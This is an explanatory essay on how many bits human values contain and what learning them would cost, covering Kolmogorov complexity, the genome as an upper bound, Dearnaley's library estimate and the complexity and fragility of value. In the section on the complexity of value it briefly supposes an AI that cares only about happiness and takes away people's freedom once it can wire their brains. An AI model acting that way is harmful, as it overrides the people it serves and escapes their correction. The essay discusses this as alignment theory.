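# How much information human values contain, and what it would cost to learn them

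## What the estimates measure

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence to do what people want. Researchers who work on it often say that human values are complicated, and a few have tried to estimate how many bits it would take to write those values down, and how much data, storage and computing a machine would need to learn them. The published estimates range from megabytes to zettabytes, a spread of about fifteen powers of ten.

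Some of that spread is uncertainty, but a good deal of it comes from people measuring different things. Dearnaley, in *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, puts the figure somewhere between 10^8 and 10^12 bytes, small enough for a USB stick. The same essay gives a ceiling of roughly ten gigabytes, which is lower than the top of that range because the ceiling assumes unlimited computing power and the range doesn't. Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, estimated the size of a blueprint of human intelligence, rather than of values, at 6 or 81 kilobytes, depending on the model. The figure in *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* is 20 billion, which is the number of demonstrations of human behaviour a learner would have to watch if values turn out to be complex.

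### Four quantities

The estimates measure description length, training data, storage and computation. One piece of software can score very differently on each. The table's example is an imaginary language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained on a trillion tokens, or word fragments. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard rule that training takes about six floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per parameter per token and running takes about two. The rest of the table assumes one byte per parameter and four bytes of text per token.

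| Quantity | What it counts | The imaginary model |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | Bits in the shortest complete description that an agreed decoder can unpack | Unknown; at most 8 GB plus some code |
| Training data | Material the learner has to see | About 4 TB |
| Storage | Room the finished product takes up | 8 GB |
| Computation, to learn | Operations during training | 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
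| Computation, to run | Operations each time somebody uses it | 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP per token |

Finzi and colleagues warn that measuring a model's description length by the storage its weights take up can badly overstate the information in them, especially when the model is large and was trained on little data.

The gap between training data and description length is usually wider. Finzi and colleagues split the information in a dataset into two parts, given a fixed limit on computing time. The first, which they call epiplexity, is the length of the program that gives the shortest total description of the data. The second is the information that remains unpredictable even with that program. They write that in a typical dataset the first part is orders of magnitude smaller than the second. A recording of somebody's week would presumably consist mostly of unpredictable details, such as the exact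 traffic noise and the wording of every email. An estimate that counts all the information in recordings will therefore be far higher than one that counts only what a learner keeps from them.

### How many bits, and for which reader

A bit here means one halving of the possibilities. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the risks of AI, explains that if sixteen offspring are born and only two survive to breed, selection has halved their number three times and so exerted three bits of pressure. Identifying one of M equally likely candidates takes log2 M bits. Princeton LIPS's *Compressing genomes* applies this to a single change in a person's DNA. Specifying its position among three billion takes about 31.5 bits, and specifying which of the three other letters replaced the original takes about 1.6 more.

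When the candidates aren't equally likely, giving the common ones shorter codes reduces the average message length. In *How Much Information is in DNA?*, Dynomight imagines a friend who communicates only by sending pictures of three pet rabbits. Each picture is a megabyte after compression. The friend sends the first rabbit half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. If the receiver already has all three pictures, the friend can send 0 for the first rabbit, 10 for the second and 11 for the third, which averages 1.5 bits per message. A receiver who has never seen the rabbits needs the full megabyte, or about eight million bits, for one picture.

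Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the formal version of description length. Fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program. The complexity of a string x is

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x and stop. How long the program runs makes no difference.

The choice of U affects K by a bounded amount. Suppose another machine T has a very short program for x. U can run an emulator of T and feed it that program, so K on U exceeds K on T by at most the length of the emulator, whatever x is. This is the invariance theorem, and Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, treats the constant as irrelevant once strings are long enough. However, *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) states that the constant can be arbitrarily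 large in practice. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. If he was right, the constant is negligible for an estimate of 100 megabytes, which is 800 million bits. Smith's lower figure is only about 48,000 bits, so a constant in the tens of thousands could be as large as the estimate itself.

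The same issue comes up in arguments about DNA. In a discussion titled *mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, one commenter denied that the size of the genome limits the complexity of the brain, because DNA is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter may be more complex than the DNA. Another replied that having an interpreter doesn't remove the need to specify a useful design. If a useful arrangement of blocks in Minecraft takes 100 bits to specify, finding it among randomly generated worlds would mean searching about 2^100 of them. Both points seem right to me. The information in the interpreter counts if the decoder doesn't already have it, but a living cell does.

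Conditional description length makes the decoder's prior knowledge explicit. It is the length of the shortest program that produces x when the machine also holds some other string y:

K(x|y) = min { |p| : U(p, y) = x }.

In Dynomight's example, one person's DNA, counting both copies, compresses to about 4.6 billion bits on its own, but to less than 120 million bits for a decoder that already has a reference human genome. Extra knowledge never lengthens the shortest description by more than a constant, because the program can ignore it. That knowledge still counts toward the total, however. Bédard proves a chain rule, which says that the shortest description of two strings together is as long as the shortest description of one plus the shortest description of the other given the first, up to a small correction. A low conditional figure therefore measures only the information that must be added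 to what the decoder already has.

For values, y might be the internet. A reader of Dearnaley's essay pointed out that specifying human values takes much less information given a snapshot of the internet, and that this smaller figure is more relevant for an AI that has learned from such data. Trained language models make it possible to measure this roughly, but it is easy to overlook that the message may be short because the decoder already holds the knowledge. Some researchers have found that one or a few directions in a model's internal activity control whether it behaves well or badly across many topics. The discussion under *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* includes the argument that this is evidence that values are simple. A commenter answered that a model probably has a single direction for "elephant" too, and nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it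 one 16-bit number.

### Short descriptions that take forever to unpack

Bédard asks how many bits it takes to send the first ten billion digits of pi. A sender who treats them as random digits uses four bits for each, or 4 × 10^10 bits in all, and grouping the digits can't reduce this below about 3.3 bits per digit. A sender who knows that the receiver has a computer can instead send a one-line instruction to compute the first 10^10 digits of 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …).

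The error of that series, however, shrinks roughly as one over the number of terms, so ten billion correct digits would take something like 10^10,000,000,000 terms, more than any computer will ever add. A program that uses a faster series is somewhat longer but does finish. A limit on running time therefore makes the description longer. Finzi and colleagues state the general rule that allowing more time never increases the total length of the best description.

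One example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level with no human data. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so the large trained network contains almost no information by Kolmogorov's measure. But for anyone without the computing power to repeat the training, the network contains information they couldn't get from the rules and algorithm alone.

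Finding a short description is a further problem. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string that looks random. Anyone with the seed can rebuild the string quickly, but Finzi and colleagues show that an observer with realistic computing power and no seed needs nearly one bit to describe each bit of the string. Similarly, a short description of human values might exist, but a learner that only watches human behaviour might not have enough computing power to recover it.

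### The complexity of value thesis

The best-known claim about the size of human values concerns their description length. Yudkowsky writes in *Complexity of value*, an article on the wiki of the forum LessWrong, that an AI would need preferences containing a large amount of data, in Kolmogorov's sense, to do the right things "without further looking at humans", that is, without human advice after it is finished.

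The condition about not looking at humans is important. The thesis doesn't rule out giving an AI that can keep observing people a fairly short starting instruction to find out what they value. Yudkowsky limits the claim to solutions that are "simple and non-meta", and takes it as a reason to build systems that learn values. So a small estimate for the starting instruction and a large one for the values themselves can both be correct.

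Yudkowsky presents the thesis as going further than the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could pursue almost any goal, including a worthless one such as making paperclips. The orthogonality thesis could be true even if the right goal were easy to write down. The article argues that it isn't easy, using the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, which includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. These don't seem to reduce to one another. For example, a system that cared only about happiness might give people some freedom while it had little power, because freedom makes them a little happier. It might then take that freedom away once it could directly set their brains to maximum happiness.

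The other main intuition comes from an imagined conversation in which a programmer tries to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI proposes a universe full of tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a human in a perfect simulation. Each time, the programmer's correction adds something the earlier ones didn't imply. Yudkowsky contrasts this with factual reasoning, which seems to have a simple core (prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence) and therefore let humans progress from finding fruit to discovering general relativity.

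The thesis would follow from three narrower propositions taken together: value comprises many independent facts, no clever principle compresses them, and small errors in the specification destroy most of the value (the fragility of value). The argument for the second rests partly on counting. Most 1,000-byte strings have no short description, and Yudkowsky notes that fewer than 1 in 1,024 can shrink to 990 bytes. The true fraction is far smaller, below one in 10^23. But the count applies to strings picked at random, whereas human values came out of physics, evolution and history. The digits of pi, which a short program can generate, also look incompressible to anyone who doesn't know where they come from.

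A commenter under *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* concluded that with infinite computing power "just a few bits" would suffice, because simple physical laws ultimately generated all the data that shaped us. Yudkowsky allows for something similar in his article. He imagines a Turing machine (an idealised computer) with 100 internal states that re-runs the evolutionary histories of a hundred billion intelligent species and picks out one similar to humanity. If the machine uses two symbols, its rule table takes about 1,700 bits to write down, and choosing one species among a hundred billion takes about 37 more. The total is far less than a page of Python code, which Yudkowsky thinks is too short to hold Frankena's list.

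The article excludes the simulation by restricting its thesis to "viable and acceptable" methods. The simulation is neither, because it needs absurd amounts of computing and would create and discard countless thinking beings. This restriction is reasonable, but it means that the thesis concerns description length under a computing limit, not Kolmogorov complexity proper. The version without a limit couldn't be proved anyway. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that no formal system can prove that a particular string has complexity above a certain constant, and Finzi and colleagues report that this constant is no more than a few thousand on typical machines. People can therefore establish an upper bound on the complexity of values by producing a description, but they can't establish a high lower bound.

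### Whether the bits are any use

In a two-part talk, the alignment researcher John Wentworth said the central challenge is to get enough bits of information about human values to narrow a search down to solutions compatible with them. A commenter objected that such bits are everywhere, because pointing a camera at anything in the world or reading anything on the internet reveals something about what humans value. The commenter said that nobody knows how to make an AI have any particular final effect on the world, and that until somebody does, the bits can't be used.

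Wentworth thought these were the same problem because a bit is the ability to cut a search space in half. If people can't use a message to narrow their search, they don't really have information about what they are searching for. The commenter replied that information sets an upper limit on what a message can achieve but doesn't guarantee that it will achieve anything. Two people with an excellent telephone line but no common language have enough bandwidth and still need a translation.

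Wentworth then granted much of this. He said it is harder to get bits that are about human values than to get enough bits, and Shannon's formula measures the amount of information, not what it is about. He calls the underlying difficulty the pointers problem: people's values concern things in their mental models of the world, such as a friend's happiness, which nobody can observe directly. In *The Big Picture Of Alignment (Talk Part 2)* he ranks it as the most important barrier to alignment.

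The commenter seems to be right about what a bit count can show. A system could hold every bit in every estimate and still pursue something else. But it doesn't follow that learning values and aiming a system at them are independent tasks. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) argues against learning to aim a system at anything before studying values. Its reason is that the aiming mechanism can't always be cleanly separated from the target, so knowing the target can help with the aiming.

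### Whose values, and in what form

Even with the quantity and the decoder fixed, an estimate depends on what is being measured. The smallest candidate is the set of value generators, the inborn mechanisms that turn experience into values. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* explains that the genome can't directly specify a circuit that fires whenever a person thinks about death, because each brain stores that learned concept in a different place. The genome specifies adult concepts only indirectly, as a training algorithm and a dataset together specify a neural network.

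One adult's values contain more information than the first figure measures, because they include whatever the person's experience has added. A commenter under *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* warned against treating that figure as an upper limit on the information in an adult's values. The brain's reward system may be simple, the commenter argued, but what a mind learns also depends on its very long and specific training data. That objection looks sound under realistic computing limits. The commenter also doubted that values fill all the brain's spare capacity.

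A predictive model of a person has to reproduce what they would say or do, including slips and bad habits, so it contains much that isn't value. The person's values may also be hard to extract from it. The essay *what is the alignment problem* lists stated preferences and revealed preferences (the ones people show by their choices) among the things that are not human values.

At one gigabyte each, storing the values of eight billion people would take eight exabytes, or 8 × 10^18 bytes. People have a great deal in common, so storing a shared reference plus individual differences would take less, as it does with genomes, but nobody knows how much less. Even a complete record of everyone's values would not settle what to do, because the values would still have to be combined. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a talk on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, objects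 to averaging and vote-counting because values depend on context. For example, a big family in the countryside needs different values from a single person in a city.

Dearnaley estimates something more modest, which is how much data about humans an AI would need to act acceptably, so that people could reasonably trust it to, say, cure cancer. The data has to let the AI understand that people want a cure, what they would and would not accept to get one, and how to avoid killing everyone in the process, but it needn't contain the cure itself. Dearnaley also assumes that the AI can already consult a language model and a crawl of the internet, so the figure of 10^8 to 10^12 bytes is a conditional description length for a deliberately lenient target.

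## The human genome as an upper bound

The inborn mechanisms that turn experience into values grow from a fertilised egg, whose instructions are almost all DNA. The known length of human DNA therefore sets an upper limit on the information needed to specify those mechanisms. Dearnaley also uses it as an upper limit on the information in human values themselves. That second limit depends on a computer far more powerful than people could build, and it leaves out whatever history has contributed to our values.

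### The size of the genome

One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the copy comes to 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Everybody has two copies, one from each parent. The essay *mechanisms too simple for humans to design* counts both and gets 1.55 gigabytes, less than the 2.1 gigabytes it gives for Microsoft Word. But the two copies are nearly identical, so one is enough for estimating what people have in common.

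Most of the smaller figures leave something out. In the table, the percentages for compression and exons come from Dynomight, and the 10% comes from *mechanisms too simple for humans to design*. The megabyte figures follow from these percentages by simple arithmetic.

| What the figure counts | Size | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| All the DNA in one copy | 775 MB | The second copy |
| The same copy, compressed without a reference genome | About 580 MB | Only repetition |
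| The 10% that natural selection maintains | About 78 MB | DNA that mutates with no noticeable effect |
| One person's differences from a reference genome, both copies | Under 15 MB | Everything that all humans share |
| Exons, the parts that code for proteins | About 8 MB | The DNA that controls when and where cells make each protein |

The exon figure is too low for this purpose. Enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that make a gene up to a million letters away more likely to switch on, can sit inside the sections that cells discard when they make a protein. Without enhancers, the genome would specify proteins but not how to build a brain. The figure for individual differences is also too low, because the DNA that varies least between people is often the most important.

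A forum commenter once put human values at about 70 megabytes, saying that current compression reduces the genome to that size. That figure matches neither kind of compression in the table. It is close to the size of the part of the genome that selection maintains, though the commenter didn't mention selection. The commenter also reasoned differently from Dearnaley, starting from the idea that most creatures behave roughly as if they were trying to spread their own genes, so that the genome itself specifies the goal. People who use contraception are a problem for that idea but not for Dearnaley, who treats the genome as a recipe for a person whose goals somebody can then study.

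Dynomight proposes a more useful quantity, the length of the shortest DNA, after compression, that would still grow into somebody who looks and behaves the same. Dynomight guesses that between 2% and 25% of the DNA would be enough, or 60 to 750 megabytes. Those sizes are double the correct figure, because the calculation starts from 12 billion bits, which already includes two bits per letter, and then multiplies by two again. The corrected range is 30 to 375 megabytes for both copies of the genome. Nobody can test the guess yet, because nobody knows what much of our DNA does.

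There is a theoretical reason to expect the working part to be fairly small. Suppose that L letters of a genome matter, that copying changes each letter with probability μ, and that each parent has T offspring. The expected number of offspring with no harmful changes is then

T(1 − μ)^L.

A design gradually disappears if each copy produces, on average, fewer than one error-free copy. So if each copy is copied T times and each character has a probability μ of changing, the design's length L can't be much more than ln T / μ. *mechanisms too simple for humans to design* illustrates this with tweets that users copy imperfectly. If each tweet gets ten copies and each character has a 1% chance of changing, the limit is about 229 characters, and doubling the length would require a hundred copies. The formula limits only the number of letters that matter, not the total length of a genome, because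 the other letters can change freely. A commenter added that selection also acts on sperm, eggs and embryos, which makes the limit looser than a count of births would suggest.

The same essay cites an estimate from the 1960s by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, who thought our ancestors had gained about 0.2 bits of genetic information a year since the Cambrian period. Over roughly 540 million years, that adds up to 108 million bits, or 13.5 megabytes. That total excludes anything earlier life had accumulated, such as the basic machinery of the cell. But brains mostly evolved later, so the estimate hints that the part of the genome relevant to values is nearer to ten megabytes than to 775.

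### Growing a society from ten gigabytes

Dearnaley begins by imagining an enormously powerful computer that is given the human genome, the genomes of enough crop species to support a farming society, and some basic biochemistry. The biochemistry includes the table that matches each three-letter group of DNA to an amino acid, and perhaps a way to recognise the sections that cells cut out. The computer also gets facts about the Earth, such as its climate and how common each element is. These inputs total of the order of ten gigabytes.

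From these the computer simulates a human body, atom by atom if necessary. Because people live in groups, it also simulates whole societies. It runs them for as long as necessary, studying both what the inhabitants do and what happens inside their brains, until it has worked out their values to any desired precision. Dearnaley assumes for simplicity that nobody is worried about the suffering of simulated people.

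Most of the ten gigabytes has nothing to do with humans. Human DNA takes up 775 megabytes, which leaves room for about 37 billion base pairs of crops and everything else. The table of amino acids takes only about 280 bits, since it has 64 entries, each with 21 possible values (twenty amino acids and a stop signal). Dearnaley therefore uses roughly the size of the human genome as the upper bound, and suspects that even this is one or two orders of magnitude too high. Much of the genome is probably junk, and some of the rest would be predictable to anyone who knew that it had to produce a viable, intelligent species.

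The list is missing at least two things. A newborn baby can't survive alone, so the simulation needs a womb for the first generation and somebody to bring them up. It also needs a program to study the simulated society and work out its values, including which of its members' wants, habits and mistakes should count. Dearnaley leaves that job to a superhuman AI. If the decoder doesn't already include such an AI, its code belongs in the total, and nobody knows how long that code would be. This second omission seems more serious, since deciding what counts as a value is a large part of the original problem.

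### A bound on the machinery that produces values

Wentworth draws a more modest conclusion from the size of the genome. In the discussion under *The big picture of alignment talk part 1*, a listener summarised his argument that, because the genome is small, the generators of human values that people can't pick up from their surroundings can be no more complex than "tens or hundreds" of things like a fuzzy face detector. The listener asked whether this contradicted the complexity of value thesis. Wentworth said it didn't, because the thesis is about values and his estimate is about what generates them.

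He also described how the estimate could be useful. If researchers worked out the generators, they could give an AI the sort of data people grow up with. The AI should then arrive at human values, to within the ordinary variation between people in similar environments.

The unit is vague because nobody in the discussion said how many bits a fuzzy face detector takes. If each took ten kilobytes, three hundred would come to three megabytes. A face detector is still a sensible example of what DNA can specify. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* explains that the nerve cells leading from the eye are in predictable places, so the genome could connect a cute-face detector to them and have it trigger a reward. The genome can't do the same for learned concepts, such as a person's social status, and the essay infers that the inborn machinery is relatively simple.

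Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, makes the most specific estimate in *Book review*, his review of Gareth Leng's book about the hypothalamus. This region takes up about 0.3% of the adult human brain. Byrnes compares its job to "business logic", such as the tax rules in tax software, as opposed to general-purpose code for running a database. For example, stimulating one group of its cells makes an animal eat more. There are dozens of such groups, perhaps hundreds. Byrnes guesses, with low confidence, that reasonably complete pseudocode for the human hypothalamus would run to a few thousand lines, and "certainly not millions".

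At fifty characters a line, three thousand lines would take 150 kilobytes, about one five-thousandth of the raw genome. But the lines are pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program for human readers, so a line about hunger relies on the reader knowing how to tell whether a body is hungry. The estimate also covers only the hypothalamus. A footnote to *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* attributes the thousands of lines to the "steering system" in the brainstem, but Byrnes treats the brainstem as an addition, with further inborn rules such as which muscles to contract when vomiting and how to guess whether there is a snake in view. He gives no figure for the hypothalamus and brainstem together.

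A 2019 study covered in the review makes the guess easier to believe. The study, led by anatomist Larry Swanson, divided the hypothalamus into 130 regions and found 7,982 connections out of a possible 16,770. A list of which connections exist needs at most 16,770 bits, or about two kilobytes. The list would leave out what the connections do. Byrnes also thinks the most important divisions are between groups of cells that produce different signalling chemicals, and these groups don't follow the visible regions. But a description many times as long would still fit in a few hundred kilobytes.

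All these small estimates rely on the assumption that people learn most of what is in their brains. Byrnes believes that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain essentially all the inborn rules, and that the other 96% of the brain by volume runs learning algorithms. According to Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, the cortex starts out a bit like an untrained neural network, equally ready to learn to drive a car or produce language.

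Some behaviour geneticists think this gives genes too small a role. Twin studies attribute, on average, about half of the variation in human traits to genetic differences, and political and religious attitudes are among the heritable traits. One critic also argued that if the genome could specify only what it can inspect in an adult, it couldn't build a spine or a retina either.

The comparison with the spine isn't very persuasive, because a spine grows in the same place in everybody, unlike a learned concept. The twin studies are harder to dismiss, but they measure how much of the variation between people comes from genes, not how much information the genes contain. A small inborn difference in how rewarding somebody finds new experiences could lead to quite different politics. One person's DNA also differs from a reference genome by less than 15 megabytes of information, so any genetic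 differences in values must fit within that. The evidence therefore counts against the claim that genes supply only a few crude drives, but it doesn't raise the overall upper bound.

### Objections to the bound

The information in the cell that reads the DNA also counts towards the total, unless the decoder already has such a cell. A commenter on *mechanisms too simple for humans to design* guessed that lizard DNA in a human egg and womb would not produce a lizard. If so, some of the information needed to make an animal is in the egg.

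The count already includes much of that machinery, because the genome contains the genes for the proteins that read it. According to the essay, any information in the physical structure of cells adds little, since evolution doesn't work on it the way it works on DNA. Another commenter would be surprised if translating the language of cells into an ordinary programming language added more than one to ten megabytes. These are guesses, but ten megabytes would add only about 1% to the raw genome. It would more than double the exon figure, so the objection matters most to people who want a very low estimate.

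A third commenter defended the bound by comparing the genome to a spy's note that contains only "85". A counter-espionage officer who intercepts the note can't interpret it, but can tell that it gives the spy's superiors little new information. Similarly, about 25,000 genes have to account for every specific inborn connection in the brain as well as the rest of the body. One such connection makes the body burn less energy on keeping warm when food is short. Chemistry doesn't favour it over thousands of useless connections, so some DNA must specify it. This limits how many such connections there can be, however complicated an embryo's growth is.

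A listener raised a separate problem with Wentworth's narrower bound. They understood the talk as setting aside genes for "mere biology", such as those that humans share with plants, and thought this was a mistake. Thyroid disorders affect people's moods, and moods affect the values they express. People might also value different things if they saw ultraviolet light, felt no pain in their skin or went through adolescence in two days. Another comment, on *The big picture of alignment talk part 1*, made a related point about bodily sensations, which tell people about the world and how they relate to it.

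This is a good reason not to count only the genes for the brain, but it doesn't affect a bound based on the whole genome, which includes the genes for the thyroid. A description of the generators also may not need every gene that builds the thyroid. A model of how thyroid hormones change mood might be enough, and that could be much shorter than the genes.

Culture is a more serious difficulty. One listener pointed out that Stone Age people had nearly the same genes as we do but did not have modern values. Another doubted that a human raised without any culture would even be generally intelligent in the way people are. *Computational anatomy of human values* argues that human values are mainly concepts that people learn through language and store in the cortex, with simple inborn rewards tying them to behaviour. This could explain why culture matters so much. The essay warns that it is speculative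 and probably wrong in many details, but if its main idea is right, much of what people mean by justice or dignity isn't in DNA.

Wentworth found the claim about culture plausible and said that it mostly didn't affect his argument, because culture is part of the environment and an AI could learn from that too. This is a fair defence of the estimate for the generators. It means, though, that the full cost of describing somebody's values has several parts:

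K(values) ≤ K(genome) + K(environment | genome) + K(procedure) + a small correction.

Here the environment is everything the person has experienced, and the procedure is the program that grows the person and reads off the values. The genome limits only the first term. Brains also develop partly at random, so describing one particular person would take some extra bits.

Dearnaley avoids the environment term by letting the simulated society produce its own culture. There is no reason to expect its languages, religions and political history to match ours, so anyone who wanted the values of people on Earth today would have to specify how the two histories differ. Dearnaley accepts this and applies the ceiling only to values apart from history and social context.

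A simple reward system limits the complexity of what AlphaZero learns, but not the complexity of the values a person learns. If a programmer reversed AlphaZero's reward, a change of about one bit, the program would learn to be superhumanly good at losing at Go. A short program would still be enough to produce the new network, because AlphaZero creates its own training data by playing against itself, whereas a child's training data comes from outside. Dearnaley's simulated society is more like AlphaZero, since everything its members learn comes from the starting files and the laws of physics.

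### The cost of unpacking it

The genome takes almost no storage, but deriving human values from it would take an enormous amount of computation. Dearnaley imagines a quantum computer that could simulate every atom in a human body at a reasonable speed, and says that simulating a society would take even more power.

A rough calculation, which isn't Dearnaley's, shows how much computation this would take. A human body contains about 7 × 10^27 atoms, and molecular simulations usually advance about 10^-15 seconds per step. If each atom takes 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) per step, simulating one second of one person's life takes 7 × 10^44 FLOP, and the first twenty years take about 4 × 10^53. A machine that does 10^18 FLOP per second would need around 10^28 years. This estimate covers only one person and leaves out quantum effects, the crops that person would eat and the people they would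 talk to.

Dearnaley expects that a very capable AI could reduce this computation by many orders of magnitude, because a lot of the detail in a living body averages out. He doesn't estimate how many, and says the remainder might still be ludicrous. If the AI reduced it by a factor of 10^20, the same machine would take about 140 million years to simulate one person growing to adulthood. A simulation that starts from neurons would need far less computation, but the genome doesn't contain the wiring of a brain, so somebody would have to get it from a scan.

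For this reason Dearnaley doesn't use the genome for the practical estimate of 10^8 to 10^12 bytes. That estimate is for information that a mildly superhuman AI could read. Dearnaley suspects that a complete model of human values, as opposed to this starting information, would be "truly vast" in any useful format less compressed than the genome.

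## A library of books about people

Dearnaley's practical estimate is based on books, because a mildly superhuman AI could read them but couldn't grow a society from DNA. The estimate ranges from 10^8 bytes, or about twenty reference works, to 10^12 bytes, or about ten thousand reference works with many pictures.

### Twenty books or ten thousand

The low end of the estimate comes from zookeeping. Keepers look after most kinds of animal, and breed most of them, without simulating their cells. They read some books, perhaps take a degree, and call a vet when they need one. Dearnaley would be fairly confident that a competent AI of human-level ability could look after one species if it had read about twenty 1,000-page volumes, ten on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine, without much overlap between them.

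An estimate of what parents know gives a similar figure. A handful of good parenting books, about 10 megabytes with some illustrations, can noticeably improve how someone brings up a child. Dearnaley reasons that parents must know more in total than these books add, and guesses ten times as much, or 100 megabytes. He also guesses that parents learn more of this than they are born with, because people whose own parents were bad often do badly themselves. This is weak evidence, since those people also inherited their parents' genes.

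For the high estimate, Dearnaley imagines a hundred 1,000-page volumes on each of a hundred subjects, such as medicine, ergonomics, sociology and ecology, that might help an AI avoid killing, damaging or silencing people.

A page holds about 3,000 characters at one byte each, so a 1,000-page book is about 3 megabytes of plain text.

| Anchor | Plain text at 3 MB a book | Dearnaley's figure | The same, well illustrated |
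|---|---|---|---|
| Zookeeping and veterinary medicine, 20 books | 60 MB | 100 MB | 1 GB |
| What parents know | No count of books | 100 MB | No separate figure |
| A hundred subjects, 10,000 books | 30 GB | 100 GB | 1 TB |

The words alone take up at most 3 × 10^10 bytes, and the rest of the range comes from rounding and pictures. For 10,000 books to fill a terabyte, each must average 100 megabytes, of which 97 are illustrations, or roughly one 97-kilobyte image per page. The top of the range therefore depends mostly on how many pictures the books contain and how heavily those pictures are compressed.

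Dearnaley ignores the compression of text because it would change the answer by less than a factor of ten. That is only just true by the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that English carries about one bit of information per letter, since a plain text file uses eight. At that rate, the twenty books shrink to 7.5 megabytes and the ten thousand to just under 4 gigabytes. Repetition would reduce the larger library further, because a hundred medical textbooks would all explain the circulation of the blood.

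Some estimates fall well below this range. In a forum discussion about alien zookeepers, one participant guessed that aliens who already knew Earth's biochemistry could keep most of their captive humans alive with a textbook, or even a long chapter of one. A fifty-page chapter is 150 kilobytes, more than six hundred times smaller than Dearnaley's low figure. Another participant thought the aliens would need a guide of kilobytes to megabytes and expected them to learn the rest from data.

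Much of the spread reflects different standards of care. Dearnaley thinks twenty books would let an AI look after people about as well as a zoo looks after animals, which he admits isn't a great life. He accepts it because it is better than extinction, as long as there is a good chance of improvement afterwards. The library is meant as a starting point for an AI that goes on learning, and he assumes the right values have a "basin of attraction", a range of starting points from which such an AI would move towards them. If there is no basin, he thinks zoo conditions are the best people could hope for.

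A theorem by Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, treats alignment as a negotiation in which N agents, including humans, have to come within ε of agreement on each of M objectives, with probability at least 1 − δ. Once M or N is large enough, no amount of computing power or rationality avoids the communication overhead, and Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. This does not refute Dearnaley's argument, because the theorem bounds communication between agents. Nayebi also proposes cutting down or prioritising the objectives, which Dearnaley has already done by asking only for a system that people could live with.

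### What the reader gets for free

Dearnaley counts only the information that somebody would have to assemble specially for alignment, and leaves out anything developers would build anyway. Similarly, a veterinary manual doesn't explain basic concepts such as pain or the days of the week.

The largest item left out of the library's size is the ability to understand human language and connect the words to the world. Dearnaley calls this translating between human and AI modes of thought, and argues that developing it is ordinary capabilities research. An AI without this ability would also be less dangerous, since it would have to rediscover its own technology before it could improve itself. For an AI that has it, he would prefer to replace most of the library with a bibliography of trusted sources. At 200 bytes an entry, a list of 10,000 books takes 2 megabytes instead of 30 gigabytes, plus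 a translation program of unknown length.

Dearnaley lets the AI consult the language model to simulate human reactions. Parents can guess how a child will feel because they are human, but an AI would need a substitute. It could ask the model how happy a person would be under certain conditions and what they would complain about most, or have it imitate posts on Mumsnet, a British parenting forum. It could repeat each prompt many times to gather statistics. Dearnaley's estimate of the library's size includes the prompts but not the model. An 8-gigabyte model would be eighty times the size of the low-end library, and it already contains a good deal of information about human values.

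Unlike a panda, people would also tell their keeper what is wrong with their enclosure. If eight billion people each wrote one kilobyte of complaints a year, the AI would receive 8 terabytes annually, eight times the top of Dearnaley's range. The estimate excludes this feedback, although its low end depends heavily on it.

The length of zookeeping books doesn't show that some animals died before earlier keepers learned what to write in them. Each death taught the keepers a little, and they could usually replace the animal from the wild. Medicine has a comparable record for humans, but nobody has a record of what happens when a superhuman AI looks after people.

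### Nine digits out of ten

A library of this size would contain mistakes, and according to the fragility thesis, a small mistake could lose almost everything of value. Yudkowsky compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to somebody 90% similar to your friend. He also argues that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness may create none of the value, rather than 95% of it.

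Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* gives examples of minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. Another wants the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it gives itself only the feelings. A third doesn't value conscious experience and makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure this is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose loss alone would be fatal, but not that this is true of every value.

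Dearnaley answers that the harm would depend on what the errors were about. If an AI had 99.9% of the 10,000 books right, the errors would fill ten books. Digits in a phone number are an arbitrary code, so one wrong digit is as bad as another, but facts about looking after people vary greatly in importance. A doctor who has memorised 99.99% of a textbook but believes that large doses of strychnine cure colds is dangerous, though most possible errors of that size would be harmless or merely annoying. Similarly, many faults in an airliner's engines or controls could kill everyone on board, while its seats, galley and lighting can fail without causing a crash.

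Dearnaley argues that every part of human values could be equally vital only through a huge coincidence or strong interactions between all the parts. Evolved systems tend to avoid such interactions because they are fragile, and living cells have many feedback loops that stop a change in one process from upsetting the others. He guesses that bad parents are right about 90% of parenting, and that the difference between good and perfect parents lies somewhere between 99% and 99.99%. A keeper who was only 90% right would probably kill the animals quickly. A forum commenter made the same point by comparing values to a phone book, which can lose one entry and keep the rest, rather than to a phone number, which doesn't work with a digit missing.

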